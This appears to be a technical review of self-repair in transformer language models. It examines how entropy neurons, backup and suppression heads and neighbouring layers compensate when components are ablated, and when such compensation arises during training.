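Neuron 11.2378, the strongest example in GPT-2 Small, makes the model's predictions less confident. This slightly raises the loss when the model is right but prevents large losses when it is confidently wrong. The neuron is especially active during repeated text, where induction heads make the model very confident about the next token. When Stolfo and colleagues kept the neuron's activation from rising above its usual level on repeated passages, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

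Token-frequency neurons raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is. A model with little information about the next token should predict each token in proportion to its overall frequency, and these neurons move predictions toward or away from that distribution. Pythia-410M otherwise overestimates common tokens, so one of its token-frequency neurons moves predictions toward the distribution by promoting rare ones.

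Stolfo and colleagues showed that both kinds of neuron regulate confidence, but did not show that either compensates for an ablation. Their closest experiment switched off induction heads in GPT-2 Small during repeated text by making them attend only to the first token, as they do when there is nothing to copy. Switching off head 5.1 reduced the activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Also switching off two other induction heads brought the activation close to its level on text without repetition. They measured the change in the neuron's activation, but not how much of the correct token's logit this change restored.

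An entropy neuron could contribute to self-repair by switching off after an ablation. Suppose the correct token would lead by 6 logits without the neuron, and the neuron reduces that lead to 4.8 by making the model divide by a factor 1.25 times as large. An ablation then removes 2 of the 6 logits. If the neuron stays active, the lead is 4/1.25 = 3.2, a fall of 1.6. If it switches off, the lead is 4, a fall of only 0.8. But if the ablation removes all 6 logits, the neuron cannot restore any of the lead, because rescaling can only enlarge a lead that still exists.

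The neuron's response may also depend on the type of ablation. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced head 5.1's output with its average over repeated text, the neuron's activation fell only to about 8. They conclude that the neuron mostly responds to a general signal that text is repeating, rather than to the particular token the head predicts. This kind of mean ablation removes the head's support for a specific token but leaves the general signal in place, so the neuron would keep lowering the model's confidence and repair little of the damage.

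If entropy neurons do compensate, earlier measurements may have attributed their contribution to normalization. Rushing and Nanda calculated normalization's share of self-repair by subtracting the changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLP layers from the total. An entropy neuron has almost no direct effect, so its response would be included in the remainder. Some of the roughly 30% attributed to normalization could therefore come from neurons that learned to adjust the scale. Neurons cannot contribute to self-repair for heads in the last layer of the Pythia models, because no neuron comes after those heads.

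Stolfo and colleagues suggest that dropout may also encourage entropy neurons to form. They compared two versions of Pythia-160M that differed only in whether training applied dropout to the residual stream. With dropout, the directions that already affected the logits least affected them even less, so entropy neurons could write more to those directions with little direct effect on the logits. Dropout is not necessary, since Pythia-410M was trained without it and also has entropy neurons. The comparison did not measure self-repair.

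### Can calibration explain quiet backup heads?

If self-repair came mainly from calibration, the components that respond to an ablation should oppose the leading token in the intact model. Negative heads do this, as do the late MLP layers of the Chinchilla-type model and many of the most helpful neurons in Pythia-160M. For these components, calibration explains well why opposing a prediction that is often right could still lower the training loss.

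Calibration explains backup heads much less well. A component that only stops suppressing "Mary" can raise its contribution to zero but no higher. Gong and colleagues measured the eight backup heads' combined contribution to "Mary" and found that it was already positive before the ablation and roughly tripled afterwards. Some of the eight may have suppressed "Mary" individually, but weaker suppression is unlikely to account for most of the increase.

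An extension of the hypothesis could explain why backup heads normally contribute little. If they copied "Mary" at full strength alongside the name movers, they might make the model overconfident. Training could then have made them copy less once earlier heads had copied the name, which would fit the weights that McDougall and colleagues examined. On this view, training for calibration would reduce unnecessary support for a prediction as well as produce heads that oppose it.

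On the sentences about Mary and John, GPT-2 Small does not show the overconfidence that this would require. Its average lead for the right name corresponds to a probability of about 97%, but it ranks that name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. If anything, it is underconfident in choosing between the names, so more support from the backup heads would lower its loss on these sentences. But the sentences are artificial and unusually predictable, and the heads learned their behaviour from ordinary text, where copying the remaining name is more often a mistake.

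Researchers could test the extended hypothesis on ordinary text. They would find passages where the name movers are active and the backup heads are quiet, then make the backup heads copy the same name at full strength. If calibration keeps the backup heads quiet, the average loss should rise, mainly because of passages where a different token comes next. If the loss stays the same or falls, something else must be holding them back.

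The effect of model size is also hard to interpret. McDougall and colleagues found weaker suppression heads in Llama 2 than in smaller models, and on sentences like those about Mary and John they found no division between heads that support the right name and heads that oppose it. They suggest that models with more heads spread the same behaviour more widely. Large models may also avoid more of the overconfidence, for example by learning when not to copy. With less opposition, less of it could disappear after an ablation, which would help explain why Gupta and colleagues found less repair in the larger Pythia and OPT models after rounding the weights of name-retrieving heads.

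## Imprecise contributions and the components that offset them

An early component can be imprecise in ways other than overconfidence. It may write too little, or too much on some texts and too little on others. According to the balancing hypothesis, later components learn to offset such errors and respond to an ablation as they would to an unusually large error.

The training loss depends on the sum of what the components write, not on how they divide it. If "Mary" needs a lead of 5 logits, two components can write 5 and 0, 4 and 1, or 7 and −2, and the loss is the same. If we consider only direct effects, the loss also has the same slope with respect to each contribution. Gradient descent can therefore adjust a later component that reads the faulty output instead of fixing the component that made the error.

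No published source appears to state the hypothesis in exactly this form, but several come close. McGrath and colleagues describe a "counterbalancing function" of late MLP layers. Patrawala and colleagues suggest layers might contribute too much and leave the excess for later layers to correct. Ahmad and colleagues use the word "counterweight" for a later component that opposes an earlier one. None of them works out when training would favour such a component.

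### Two noisy estimates of one answer

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how correcting ordinary errors can produce something that looks like a backup. Let u be the right contribution to a logit. An early component writes x, a noisy estimate of u. A later component reads x, has an independent estimate v based on other evidence, and adds g · (v − x):

y = x + g · (v − x) = (1 − g) · x + g · v

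If both estimates are right on average, then

expected loss = (1 − g)² · var(x) + g² · var(v)

where var(x) and var(v) are the variances of the two errors. The loss is lowest at

g = var(x) / (var(x) + var(v))

This is the standard way to combine two independent measurements, with more weight on the more precise one.

Suppose u is 3 and the estimates are equally noisy, so g is one half. On one text, x is 3.6 and v is 2.8, so the later component adds −0.4 and the total is 3.2. On another, x is 2.4 and v is 3.2, so it adds 0.4 and the total is 2.8. The later component reduces the error from 0.6 to 0.2 on both texts, but its average contribution is zero, so an experimenter who looked only at averages would conclude that it does nothing. If the experimenter then sets x to zero, the component adds 1.4 on the first text and 1.6 on the second. The average is 1.5, which is half of the missing 3.

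In general, removing x lowers the average output from u to g · u. Self-repair is therefore (g − 1) · u − (−u) = g · u, which means the later component restores a fraction g of the loss.

| Error variance of the later estimate, relative to the earlier one | Fraction restored |
|---|---|
| Four times as large | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| A quarter as large | 80% |

Several later components can together restore more of the loss than one can. If n of them have independent estimates, each as noisy as x, the best total weights all the estimates equally, and the n components restore n/(n + 1) of the loss.

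The argument that a backup receives no gradient does not apply here, because it assumes that the backup contributes nothing in the intact model. This backup's contribution is zero only on average, and the loss depends on its contribution to each text. At g = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to g is −2 · var(x), so training on ordinary text raises g without dropout or accidental damage.

The fraction restored depends on the ratio of the two variances, so even a fairly precise component could acquire a strong backup. But the pressure to build the backup depends on the absolute size of the errors, and it must outweigh weight decay. With u = 1, equally noisy estimates and a weight decay penalty of 0.005g², g settles at 0.49 for a typical error of 0.3, 0.40 for 0.1, and 0.13 for 0.03.

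Real components probably share many of their errors, since they read the same text. If the estimates are equally noisy and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the best g is still one half, but the slope at g = 0 shrinks to −2(1 − ρ) · var(x). If the later estimate is much noisier and makes similar mistakes, the best g can even be negative. For example, if its errors are twice as large and the correlation is 0.8, the best g is −1/3. The later component then amplifies x, and an ablation does more damage than the direct effect alone. The model therefore does not predict that every later component compensates.

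### Why correct an estimate instead of sharing the work?

A network can average the two estimates without correcting anything if the early component writes x/2 and the later one ignores x and writes v/2. This sharing network gives the same output on every text as a correcting network, in which the early component writes x and the later one adds half of v − x. Both also output v/2 after the experimenter removes the early component. But the removed direct effect is u in the correcting network and only u/2 in the sharing network, so self-repair is u/2 in the first and zero in the second.

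Both networks have the same loss, so the outcome depends on the course of training. Suppose the early component writes a · x and the later one writes p · v + q · (a · x). The fraction repaired is −q. With small, equal errors and all three weights starting at zero, gradient descent ends near a = 0.46, p = 0.5 and q = 0.10, so the later component slightly reinforces the earlier one and repairs nothing. If the early component has already reached full strength when the later one starts to learn, training ends near a = 0.71, p = 0.5 and q = −0.29, so the later component makes up for 29% of the earlier one's contribution when that contribution is removed. On this account, the components that get repaired should be those that formed first.

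Even then, weight decay works against the correction. The three squared weights sum to about 0.84 in the correcting network and 0.50 in the sharing one, so decay slowly moves the network toward sharing. A correction should therefore last only if it does something that sharing cannot.

Self-repair can develop if an early component writes an imprecise estimate x and a later component has a second estimate, v, on only some texts. The total should be x where v is missing and the average of the two where v is available. If only later layers gather the evidence for v, the early component's output can't depend on whether v is available. The best solution is then for the early component to always write x in full, and for the later one to subtract half of x and add half of v when it has v. Ablating the early component would show 50% repair on texts with v and none on the others. Researchers do find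 that the repair of a single head varies greatly from token to token, although this could have other causes.

### How neighbouring layers correct each other

The opposition between neighbouring layers suggests that later components correct imprecise ones in ordinary use. Patrawala and colleagues first published this finding at NeurIPS in 2025. The cosine similarity between the vectors that neighbouring layers write averaged about −0.2, so if the two vectors are of equal length, the second layer undoes about a fifth of what the first wrote. In some pairs the similarity was as low as −0.4. Layers further apart mostly wrote in unrelated or similar directions, and the opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of each model.

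Patrawala and colleagues checked whether layers just tend to write in opposite directions in general by comparing each layer's output on one token with the next layer's output on a different token. These similarities averaged about zero, with a standard deviation of 0.03. When both outputs came from the same token, the similarities formed two clusters, a large one near −0.2 and a smaller one near +0.1. They counted a similarity below −0.1, where the two clusters separate, as a correction.

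The model of two noisy estimates also produces a negative cosine, because the later component subtracts part of the error in x. If the estimates are vectors with equally large errors, and s is the length of an error divided by the length of the right answer, then

cosine between x and g · (v − x) = −s / √(2(1 + s²))

An error 30% as long as the right answer gives a cosine of −0.2. Real layers also write new information, which moves the cosine closer to zero, so their errors would have to be larger than 30% for the model to explain the measurements.

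The opposition was absent early in the training of OLMo 7B, so training must create it. Once it appeared, it grew stronger and spread to more layers, and two OLMo 2 models developed in the same way. Patrawala and colleagues point out that this happened despite weight decay. That is some evidence that the correction lowers the loss in a way that a simpler way of dividing the computation would not.

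Two neighbouring layers could oppose each other only because both respond to the same thing in the text. To rule this out, Patrawala and colleagues varied one layer's contribution to the next layer's input in Llama 3.1 8B from zero to twice its normal size. The opposition grew roughly in proportion to the contribution, so the second layer does respond to the first.

When Patrawala and colleagues removed the contribution entirely, the similarity became positive in some layers, most strongly in early ones, meaning that the next layer now wrote partly in the direction of the missing vector. The model of two estimates predicts this, because the later component's output changes from g · (v − x) to g · v. A layer that only subtracted a fifth of what it read would have stopped opposing the missing vector, but would not be expected to write in its direction. The result suggests that some layers have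 a second source of the same information. They are more cautious, noting that the intervention puts the model in states that ordinary text does not produce, and that the compensation may be unrelated to the usual corrections.

### Proposing and rejecting features

A later layer could correct an earlier one by weakening all of the earlier layer's output or by changing only parts of it. Patrawala and colleagues distinguished these cases with the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in a layer's output for any small change in its input. They used it to calculate a value for each of 4,096 directions in the residual stream. A value of −1 means the layer cancels a small addition in that direction, 0 means it leaves the addition unchanged, and a positive value means it reinforces the addition.

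In the 50 directions that carried the largest parts of the previous layer's output, the values clustered around −1 and 0.5 where the two layers opposed each other. Where they did not, the values had a single peak at 0. A correcting layer thus removes some parts of the previous layer's output almost completely (values near −1) and strengthens others (values near 0.5).

In the interpretation that Patrawala and colleagues call "propose-and-reject", one layer writes several candidate features, and the next uses the surrounding text to remove those that do not fit. In their example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions at the token "202" in "1,808,202", and the next would keep only the one for millions.

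If this is right, tokens whose meaning depends on context should need more corrections. In text generated by Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers opposed each other on a line break, but only 7.6 on the word "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation marks also had many corrections. The marker that begins a text has no earlier context, and it had no corrections. In long documents, each additional 1,000 tokens of context added about one correction per token. These patterns fit the interpretation, but Patrawala and colleagues say they did not test it directly.

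In the model of two estimates, complete rejection corresponds to g = 1, where the later layer's estimate has no error. The interpretation also meets the condition under which correcting is better than sharing, because the later layer has gathered context that the earlier one lacked. But it explains opposition better than self-repair. A layer that rejects only wrong candidates has no opposition to withdraw when an experimenter removes the right one. Removing the right answer can trigger repair only if the later layer was also opposing that answer or can supply it.

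Normalization is another reason layers might write too much. Each attention and MLP layer usually reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, which doesn't preserve the stream's length. Suppose the stream points in the same direction on two texts but has length 10 on one and 40 on the other. The layer writes the same vector both times. If that vector has length 4, it is 40% as long as the first stream but only 10% as long as the second. A longer vector would be strong enough for the second text but too strong for the first. The next layer could then correct the excess, because its rescaled input preserves the contribution's size relative to the rest of the stream.

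Patrawala and colleagues found this explanation insufficient. Gemma 2 normalizes each layer's output as well as its input, which should make the length of the stream more predictable, and OLMo 2 normalizes the outputs instead of the inputs. But neighbouring layers opposed each other in both models. They also argue that errors of scale should lead the next layer to weaken the whole contribution, not to remove some parts and strengthen others.

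It is unclear why the next layer makes the correction. If an early layer writes something that is useful only for a while, any later layer could remove it, and an immediate correction lets only one layer use it first. The model of two estimates does not explain the timing either, because it applies to any later component with its own evidence. Correcting an error early would give the remaining layers a better input, but nobody has shown that this is the reason.

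### Counterweights and relays

In their dose experiments, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal from one or two important neurons, here called the core, from its normal strength (λ = 1) to its value on the opposite statement (λ = −1). Of the 68 later components that responded reliably, 52 are counterweights, which support the verdict more as the core's signal weakens. The other 16, called relays, support it less.

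Ahmad and colleagues measured a component's contribution at a given dose by running the model twice at that dose. In the second run, they replaced the component's activation with its activation on the twin statement, whose core they had changed by the corresponding amount in the opposite direction. The component's contribution is how much this replacement reduced the margin between the right and wrong verdicts. Both runs include the same change to the core, so that change's own effect on the margin cancels out.

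The researchers fitted a straight line to each component's contributions at λ = 1, 0 and −1, then tested it at λ = 0.5 and −0.5. The predictions typically missed by 9% of the component's range, and the lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance in the four models. A curve drawn through the same three points had about a sixth of the misfit. The experiment therefore shows that the response is smooth and close to linear, though not that it is exactly linear. This is evidence against a component that switches on at some threshold.

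The model of two estimates also predicts a nearly straight line. If an experimenter sets x to λ · u, the later component adds g · u − g · u · λ on average. The component is a counterweight if g is positive and a relay if g is negative, which can happen when the two estimates share their errors. The model also predicts the line's position, because a counterweight should contribute nothing in the intact language model and should support the right answer once the signal is gone.

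The table compares this with the contributions implied by Ahmad and colleagues' fitted lines for the strongest counterweight in each model and for one weaker neuron in Mistral.

| Neuron | Intact (λ = 1) | No signal (λ = 0) | Opposite signal (λ = −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by two noisy estimates | 0 | g · u | 2g · u |
| Qwen, layer 27, 13033 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Gemma, layer 38, 7088 | −0.85 | −0.20 | +0.46 |
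| Mistral, layer 31, 8773 | −0.79 | −0.39 | 0.00 |
| Llama, layer 23, 8972 | −0.05 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Mistral, layer 24, 4907 | 0.00 | +0.10 | +0.19 |

The weaker Mistral neuron matches the prediction almost exactly, but the four strongest counterweights do not. They oppose the right verdict in the intact model and still oppose it when the core carries no signal.

These four neurons behave more as if they erase part of the whole verdict. The core supplies a little over half of the verdict, and other components supply the rest. Suppose the core contributes λ, the other components contribute 0.8, and a neuron always writes −0.3 times the total. The neuron writes −0.54 in the intact model (λ = 1), −0.24 when the core has no signal (λ = 0), and +0.06 when the core's signal is reversed (λ = −1). In the reversed case, it supports the right verdict only because the total favors the wrong one. A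 component that switches from opposing the right verdict to supporting it therefore does not necessarily compute the right answer independently.

The size of the opposition fits this reading. According to the fitted lines, the core accounts for 39% to 77% of what each of the four neurons writes against the verdict in the intact model. The rest must be a response to something else, which is plausible if the neurons oppose the verdict signal wherever it comes from. Ahmad and colleagues also suggest that counterweights may respond to signals spread over several components. In models with two core neurons, changing both moved the later components more than changing either one alone.

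In the base version of Mistral, the counterweights restored 24–25% of the lost verdict at every dose, compared with 8–11% in the instruction-tuned version. The model of two estimates predicts a constant fraction, but an eraser that always subtracts the same share would also produce one, so the amount restored does not distinguish between the two explanations.

### What the weights reveal

In the true/false experiments, later components tended to respond more strongly when they read from directions close to the one the core writes in.

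However, Ahmad and colleagues ignored the sign of the match, so their measure cannot predict whether a component will be a counterweight or a relay. It identifies which components are well placed to respond, but does not explain why most of them learned to respond in the opposite direction.

The weights are more informative in GPT-2 Small, where Ahmad and colleagues changed the outputs of two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, on the Mary and John task. An attention head has query weights that determine what it looks for, and separate weights for which positions match and what it copies from them. Only the query weights predicted how strongly later heads responded (rank correlation 0.82 across ten heads). The name movers therefore seem to influence later heads mainly by changing where those heads attend, which is also how copy suppression works.

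Most of the measured coupling comes from the copy-suppression head, 10.7. Its slope was −0.89, about seven times as steep as the next steepest, which was −0.13 for the backup head 11.2. The slopes of all seven backup heads that the intervention could reach add up to only −0.32.

The response of head 11.10, the other main negative head, was not linear when Ahmad and colleagues changed only the outputs of the two name movers. When they also changed head 10.7's output, 11.10's response became almost linear and nearly four times as steep. Head 10.7 had apparently been offsetting much of the change before it could affect 11.10. Components that offset earlier errors can therefore also offset each other's responses, so an experimenter who intervenes on one component may underestimate how strongly another is coupled to it.

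### Is compensation already present in the intact model?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that compensation is standing rather than reactive. Their evidence supports this well for the strongest counterweights, which oppose the verdict before any intervention. The conclusion is less clear for components like the weaker Mistral neuron, whose coupling to the core is fixed in the weights but whose average contribution in the intact model is almost zero. The same line is consistent with describing such a neuron as a standing coupling or as an idle backup that responds gradually.

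The dose scale also covers only some of the ways to ablate a component. A neuron's activation is a single number, so every ablation of it falls somewhere on the scale. But an attention head writes a vector, and the scale for the name movers runs only from their output for one name to their output for the other. At the midpoint, they still write whatever the two outputs have in common, which may include a signal that they have copied a name.

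McDougall and colleagues found that something other than a strong prediction of "Mary" suppresses most backup heads. If the cause is a general sign that a name mover has acted, exchanging the names would leave that sign in place and the backups would hardly respond. That could be why their slopes are so small. When Gong and colleagues removed three name movers entirely, the eight backups gained 1.11 logits. The two experiments also used different prompts, changed different heads and measured contributions differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

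The evidence also comes mainly from one true/false task. Ahmad and colleagues chose later components by the words that their weights promote or suppress. This makes the components easy to interpret but could overrepresent those that oppose the verdict, and Ahmad and colleagues note that the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is specific to this selection. The test on GPT-2 Small avoids this problem by using heads that other researchers had already identified, but it covers only ten heads, and its results are somewhat fragile. When Ahmad and colleagues left the intact model out of the fit, two of the heads no longer had reliable slopes, and one head in an earlier layer appeared to have one even though it could not have responded to the name movers.

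Even if all compensation were standing, that would not explain why it develops. The coupling seems to arise in pretraining, but Ahmad and colleagues do not explain why a negative slope is useful. Imprecise contributions are one possible reason, and calibration is another.

Researchers could separate these explanations by looking at individual texts instead of averages. If later components correct imprecise estimates, then even without ablation they should contribute more on texts where the earlier component writes too little and less where it writes too much. Fixing such a component at its average output should raise the loss, even if that average is zero. Fixing a backup that dropout had trained would not change the loss, because the backup would be inactive on every text. A component that only reduces overconfidence would lower the logit when the prediction is too strong, but would lack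 the independent evidence needed to raise the logit when the prediction is too weak.

A more direct test would be to train small networks, without dropout, to estimate a hidden number from noisy measurements. Each network's early layer could read one measurement, and its later layer would receive four more on half of the examples. The later estimate would have a quarter of the early estimate's error variance, so if balancing produces self-repair, removing the early component should reveal repair of about 80% on the examples with extra measurements. Giving the later layer all four measurements on every example would remove the advantage of correcting over sharing, so the repair should then be much weaker or disappear.

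## When compensation appears during training

If later components learn to correct the errors of earlier ones, the corrections should appear only after the errors do. Researchers can check this order with training checkpoints. EleutherAI released 154 for each size of Pythia: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Using some of these, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) dates induction heads to around step 1,000 and function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, to around step 16,000.

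One could date self-repair in the same way, by ablating a head at every checkpoint and recording how later components respond. Measuring the repair in logits could mislead, because the amount grows with the head's direct effect. Suppose a later head always cancels 20% of what a name mover writes. Ablating the name mover reveals 0.02 logits of repair when its direct effect is 0.1 logits, and 0.4 logits when its direct effect is 2. Repair has grown twentyfold, although the later head responds to the name mover as before. The fraction repaired is more informative, as is the slope that Ahmad and colleagues measured by varying a signal in steps.

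| When the response develops | What it would fit |
|---|---|
| Before the component matters | The final normalization, or later heads that already do the same work on other texts |
| Together with the component | Redundancy, with gradient descent training several heads on the same signal |
| After the component | Later correction of its errors, or backups trained by dropout |

If compensation develops before the component it compensates for, an ablation cannot reveal it, because there is nothing to remove yet. Researchers would have to add the mature component's output to the early model and see whether components later in the network react. The order in which the component and the compensation develop also cannot show whether error correction or dropout caused the compensation, since both need a useful component to act on. Dropout can be ruled out in the Pythia models because they were trained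 without it.

### An error that a later head learns to correct

*Copying Before Suppression*, by Tejas Dahiya and Cole Blondin, gives a detailed timeline of some heads that make an error and a head that counteracts it. They followed the 160M, 410M and 1B Pythia models on the Mary and John task, and a separately trained 160M model with checkpoints every 50 steps around the critical period.

The models begin by choosing between the names at chance, then come to prefer "John", the repeated name, and only later switch to "Mary". At their lowest points, the 160M, 410M and 1B models rank "Mary" above "John" on 32%, 29% and 36% of prompts. The low point comes at step 2,000 in the two smaller models and step 1,000 in the largest. Meanwhile, the 160M model's loss on ordinary text keeps falling, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000. Nine other 160M training runs, which differed in random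 seed, data order or starting weights, all went through the same dip.

To find the cause, Dahiya and Blondin looked for heads that made the answer worse at the lowest point, and chose 21 of the 144 heads in the 160M model. Then, using new names and sentences, they replaced each head's output at the last position with its average over sentences in which no name was repeated. This raised the margin in favour of "Mary" by 0.80 logits in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model. In another test, they replaced only what the heads read at the first "John" with information about another name. The heads' support moved to that name, so they were copying.

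At this stage, the head that will later contribute most to the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" has almost no effect. In the finished 160M model, this is head 8.9, which attends to the second "John" and lowers that name's logit.

| Training step | Attention to the second "John" | Direct contribution to the logit of "John" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 (lowest accuracy) | 1% | −0.03 |
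| 3,000 | 85% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 69% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 93% | −6.22 |

Dahiya and Blondin then copied the finished head's weights into the same head at step 2,000 and left the rest of the early model unchanged. The margin rose from −0.75 to +0.85, 35% of the way to its final value. The same transplant covered 68% of the distance in the 410M model and 41% in the 1B model. Transplanting eight other heads, chosen at random, covered at most 11%. Multiplying the early head's output by as much as 16 was not enough to make the 160M model prefer "Mary", so the early head was not just a weak version of the later one.

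Copying develops before suppression, which fits the hypotheses in which later components correct earlier errors, and this order appeared without dropout. The suppressor's weights work immediately when transplanted into the early model, so that model already contains much of the information the suppressor needs. Dahiya and Blondin do not know why copying comes first. Suppression may become useful only once there is copying to counteract, or the model may happen to learn copying sooner from the training text.

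At the lowest point, the 160M model gives "John" an average probability of only 2.4% and "Mary" 1.2%, and on almost 99% of prompts its top prediction is some other token. Copying therefore does harm long before the model is confident in the copied name. This favours McDougall and colleagues' theory that suppression heads form to counteract indiscriminate copying over their theory that the heads form to hold back predictions with a probability near 1. This evidence is not decisive, because the suppressor learned from ordinary text, where the model may already have been making confident mistakes.

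None of these experiments measured self-repair. Dahiya and Blondin did not test whether head 8.9 opposes "John" less once the copying heads are gone, which it would have to do to compensate for their loss. They did find that the head depends partly on earlier computation. When they replaced the first MLP layer's output with its output on a sentence without a repeated name, the head's attention to the second "John" fell from 93% to 68%. But the head may be responding to the repetition in the text rather than to the copying heads, in which case it would not compensate for their loss.

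### Jobs that pass from one head to another

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) had earlier followed the circuits for four tasks through Pythia's training in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. In models of different sizes, name movers appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens, and copy-suppression heads appeared over the same period. That period is too long to show whether copying and suppression develop together, because it corresponds to roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000 and includes both the dip and the recovery that Dahiya and Blondin observed. Head 8.9 goes from idle to strongly active between two checkpoints only 1,000 steps apart.

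Some heads lost their functions during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", but lost this function near the end of training, just as head 11.0 took on more of it. Performance on the tasks stayed stable throughout.

The circuit's overall method also persisted. Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step of the Mary and John circuit went through the expected kinds of head. The scores remained steady after the circuit formed. They were generally above 50%, and those for the heads that write the answer were above 70%.

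Tigges and colleagues consider it plausible that self-repair contributes to this stability, but they did not test it. The loss of a head's function resembles the "natural dropout" that McGrath and colleagues proposed, but a permanent loss would not train a backup. Another head may even have taken over the work before head 4.6 stopped doing it, leaving head 4.6 free to learn something else.

The handover also took place over many training steps, during which the weights of other heads could change, whereas self-repair occurs within a single pass through the network, with all weights fixed. One could test whether self-repair played a part by ablating head 4.6 at the last checkpoint before it stops copying names. If the heads that later replace it immediately contribute more, self-repair existed before the handover and may have helped keep performance stable. Otherwise, the stability came from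 further learning.

### Why several induction heads form

Redundant heads can develop because they help a model learn faster, even if it does not need them afterwards. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers with eight attention heads per layer, no MLP layers and no dropout. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then one of the characters again. The model had to give the matching label, which an induction head in the second layer can do.

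All eight heads in the second layer developed some induction behaviour. The strongest, head 3, reached about 98% accuracy on its own, and the other seven did equally well without it. When Singh and colleagues trained new models with only one second-layer head active from the start, each reached near-perfect accuracy, but more slowly than the full model.

In this case, the model can tolerate a missing head as a side effect of fast learning. The other heads don't respond to its absence, because all eight are in the same layer. Duplicates in later layers could respond, but learning speed alone doesn't explain why they would.

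Singh and colleagues also intervened during training with a method they call clamping. They fixed part of the computation in its ideal form from the first step and watched how the model learned the rest. Without clamping, the model guessed between the two labels for a while, and then its loss fell suddenly. The clamped runs suggested that three parts had to develop together:

1. Heads in the first layer copy information about each character to the label that follows it.
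2. The induction head matches the final character to its earlier copy.
3. The induction head copies the label to the output.

When only the third part remained to be learned, the loss fell smoothly, with no plateau. The sudden fall in ordinary training can therefore happen because each part is of little use until the others work. Similarly, increasing a has little effect on the product a · b · c while b and c are close to zero.

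Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary training run and supplied the ideal form of the first two parts at each one. The third part then seemed to appear suddenly, although clamping had shown that it can develop smoothly. Measurements at checkpoints show when a component becomes effective, but not what caused or delayed its development.

The same caution applies to head 8.9, which became active after copying had begun to do harm. Clamping could test whether copying caused the suppressor to form. Researchers would train one model normally and another with the copying heads kept from passing on names. If suppression developed only in the normal model, it would be a response to copying. If it developed in both at the same time, copying would have come first in Pythia only because it is easier to learn.

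### Self-repair that grows during fine-tuning

Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, measured self-repair directly as a model trained, though only during fine-tuning. They trained GPT-2 Small on 6,360 sentences like those about Mary and John for 1 to 100 passes through the data. The average margin in favour of the right name rose from 3.55 logits to 11.56 after three passes and 26.83 after 100.

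Chhabra and colleagues applied Rushing and Nanda's measure to head 9.9, one of the three name movers. Its self-repair increased roughly linearly for much of the fine-tuning, then the trend changed abruptly. They suggest that dropout and a growing number of backup heads caused the increase, but they tested neither explanation.

Some of their other results complicate the second explanation. After three passes, head 10.10 had changed from a backup into a name mover, and its direct contribution had risen from 0.4 to 1.8 logits. A head that already contributes strongly in the intact model may have less to add when another name mover is missing, so this change could reduce repair as easily as increase it.

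A simpler explanation is that fine-tuning increased the contribution lost when head 9.9 is ablated. The head wrote more strongly in favour of the correct name, and the negative heads wrote more strongly against that name. If the negative heads cancelled the same fraction of head 9.9's output as before, self-repair measured in logits would grow without any new ability to compensate. To rule this out, Chhabra and colleagues would need to show that the repaired fraction also increased.

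Another of their experiments suggests that the negative heads follow the name movers. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on altered sentences that ended with the repeated name, so that "John" became the right answer. After five passes, the average margin had fallen to −11.06. The name movers now promoted "John", and the negative head 11.10 now suppressed "John" instead of "Mary". A copy-suppression head could change its target this way without learning anything new, because it lowers whichever name the model is about to predict.

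The calibration hypothesis does not easily explain why the negative heads grew stronger. In the unaltered sentences the remaining name is always correct, so lowering its logit at the end can only increase the loss there. The heads may still have been useful earlier in the sentence, if the training loss covered every word. For example, suppressing a second "Mary" after "When Mary and" improves the prediction.

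The dropout explanation would be easy to test. All the fine-tuning in the original study took 11 GPU hours. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of GPT-2 Small with dropout at 0.1 and another without it, then compare the fraction of head 9.9's direct effect that each repairs. A difference would show that dropout can strengthen self-repair in a model that already has it, but not that dropout created the backup heads.

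### Measuring self-repair itself over training

No published study appears to have measured self-repair across the pretraining checkpoints of a language model. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) comes closest, but in toy models. It tracks a "Hydra score", a later layer's influence on the prediction after an earlier layer is ablated, minus its influence before. The score rose during training on artificial data with a hierarchical structure, but not on data with a flat structure. Induction heads followed the same pattern. The effect therefore seems to depend on what a network learns, so the residual design alone is unlikely to explain it. However, a rising score could mean either that later layers support the prediction more after an ablation or that they oppose it less.

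The growth of suppressors in language models is only indirect evidence of when compensation appears, because a suppressor may respond to the text rather than to the component it opposes. Even if it does respond to that component, its strength sets only an upper limit on how much repair it could provide by suppressing less. The growing opposition between neighbouring layers in OLMo is also indirect evidence, because Patrawala and colleagues used only a finished Llama model to test whether one layer responds to the next. Redundant heads are even weaker evidence, because heads can be redundant without responding to other components at all.

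Existing methods would also miss some compensation. Ahmad and colleagues point out that direct effects are a less reliable measure in layers further from the output, which is why all the compensating components found so far are in late layers. If earlier layers start compensating before late ones, a study that measures only direct effects would place the start of self-repair too late in training.

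Pythia's checkpoints are public, so researchers could build a first timeline without training a new model. They would need to re-identify the name movers at each checkpoint, because heads change function during training. They could then reduce the name movers' outputs in steps and fit a slope for every later head. A new training run with checkpoints every 50 steps would give more detail between steps 1,000 and 6,000, when much of the change occurs.

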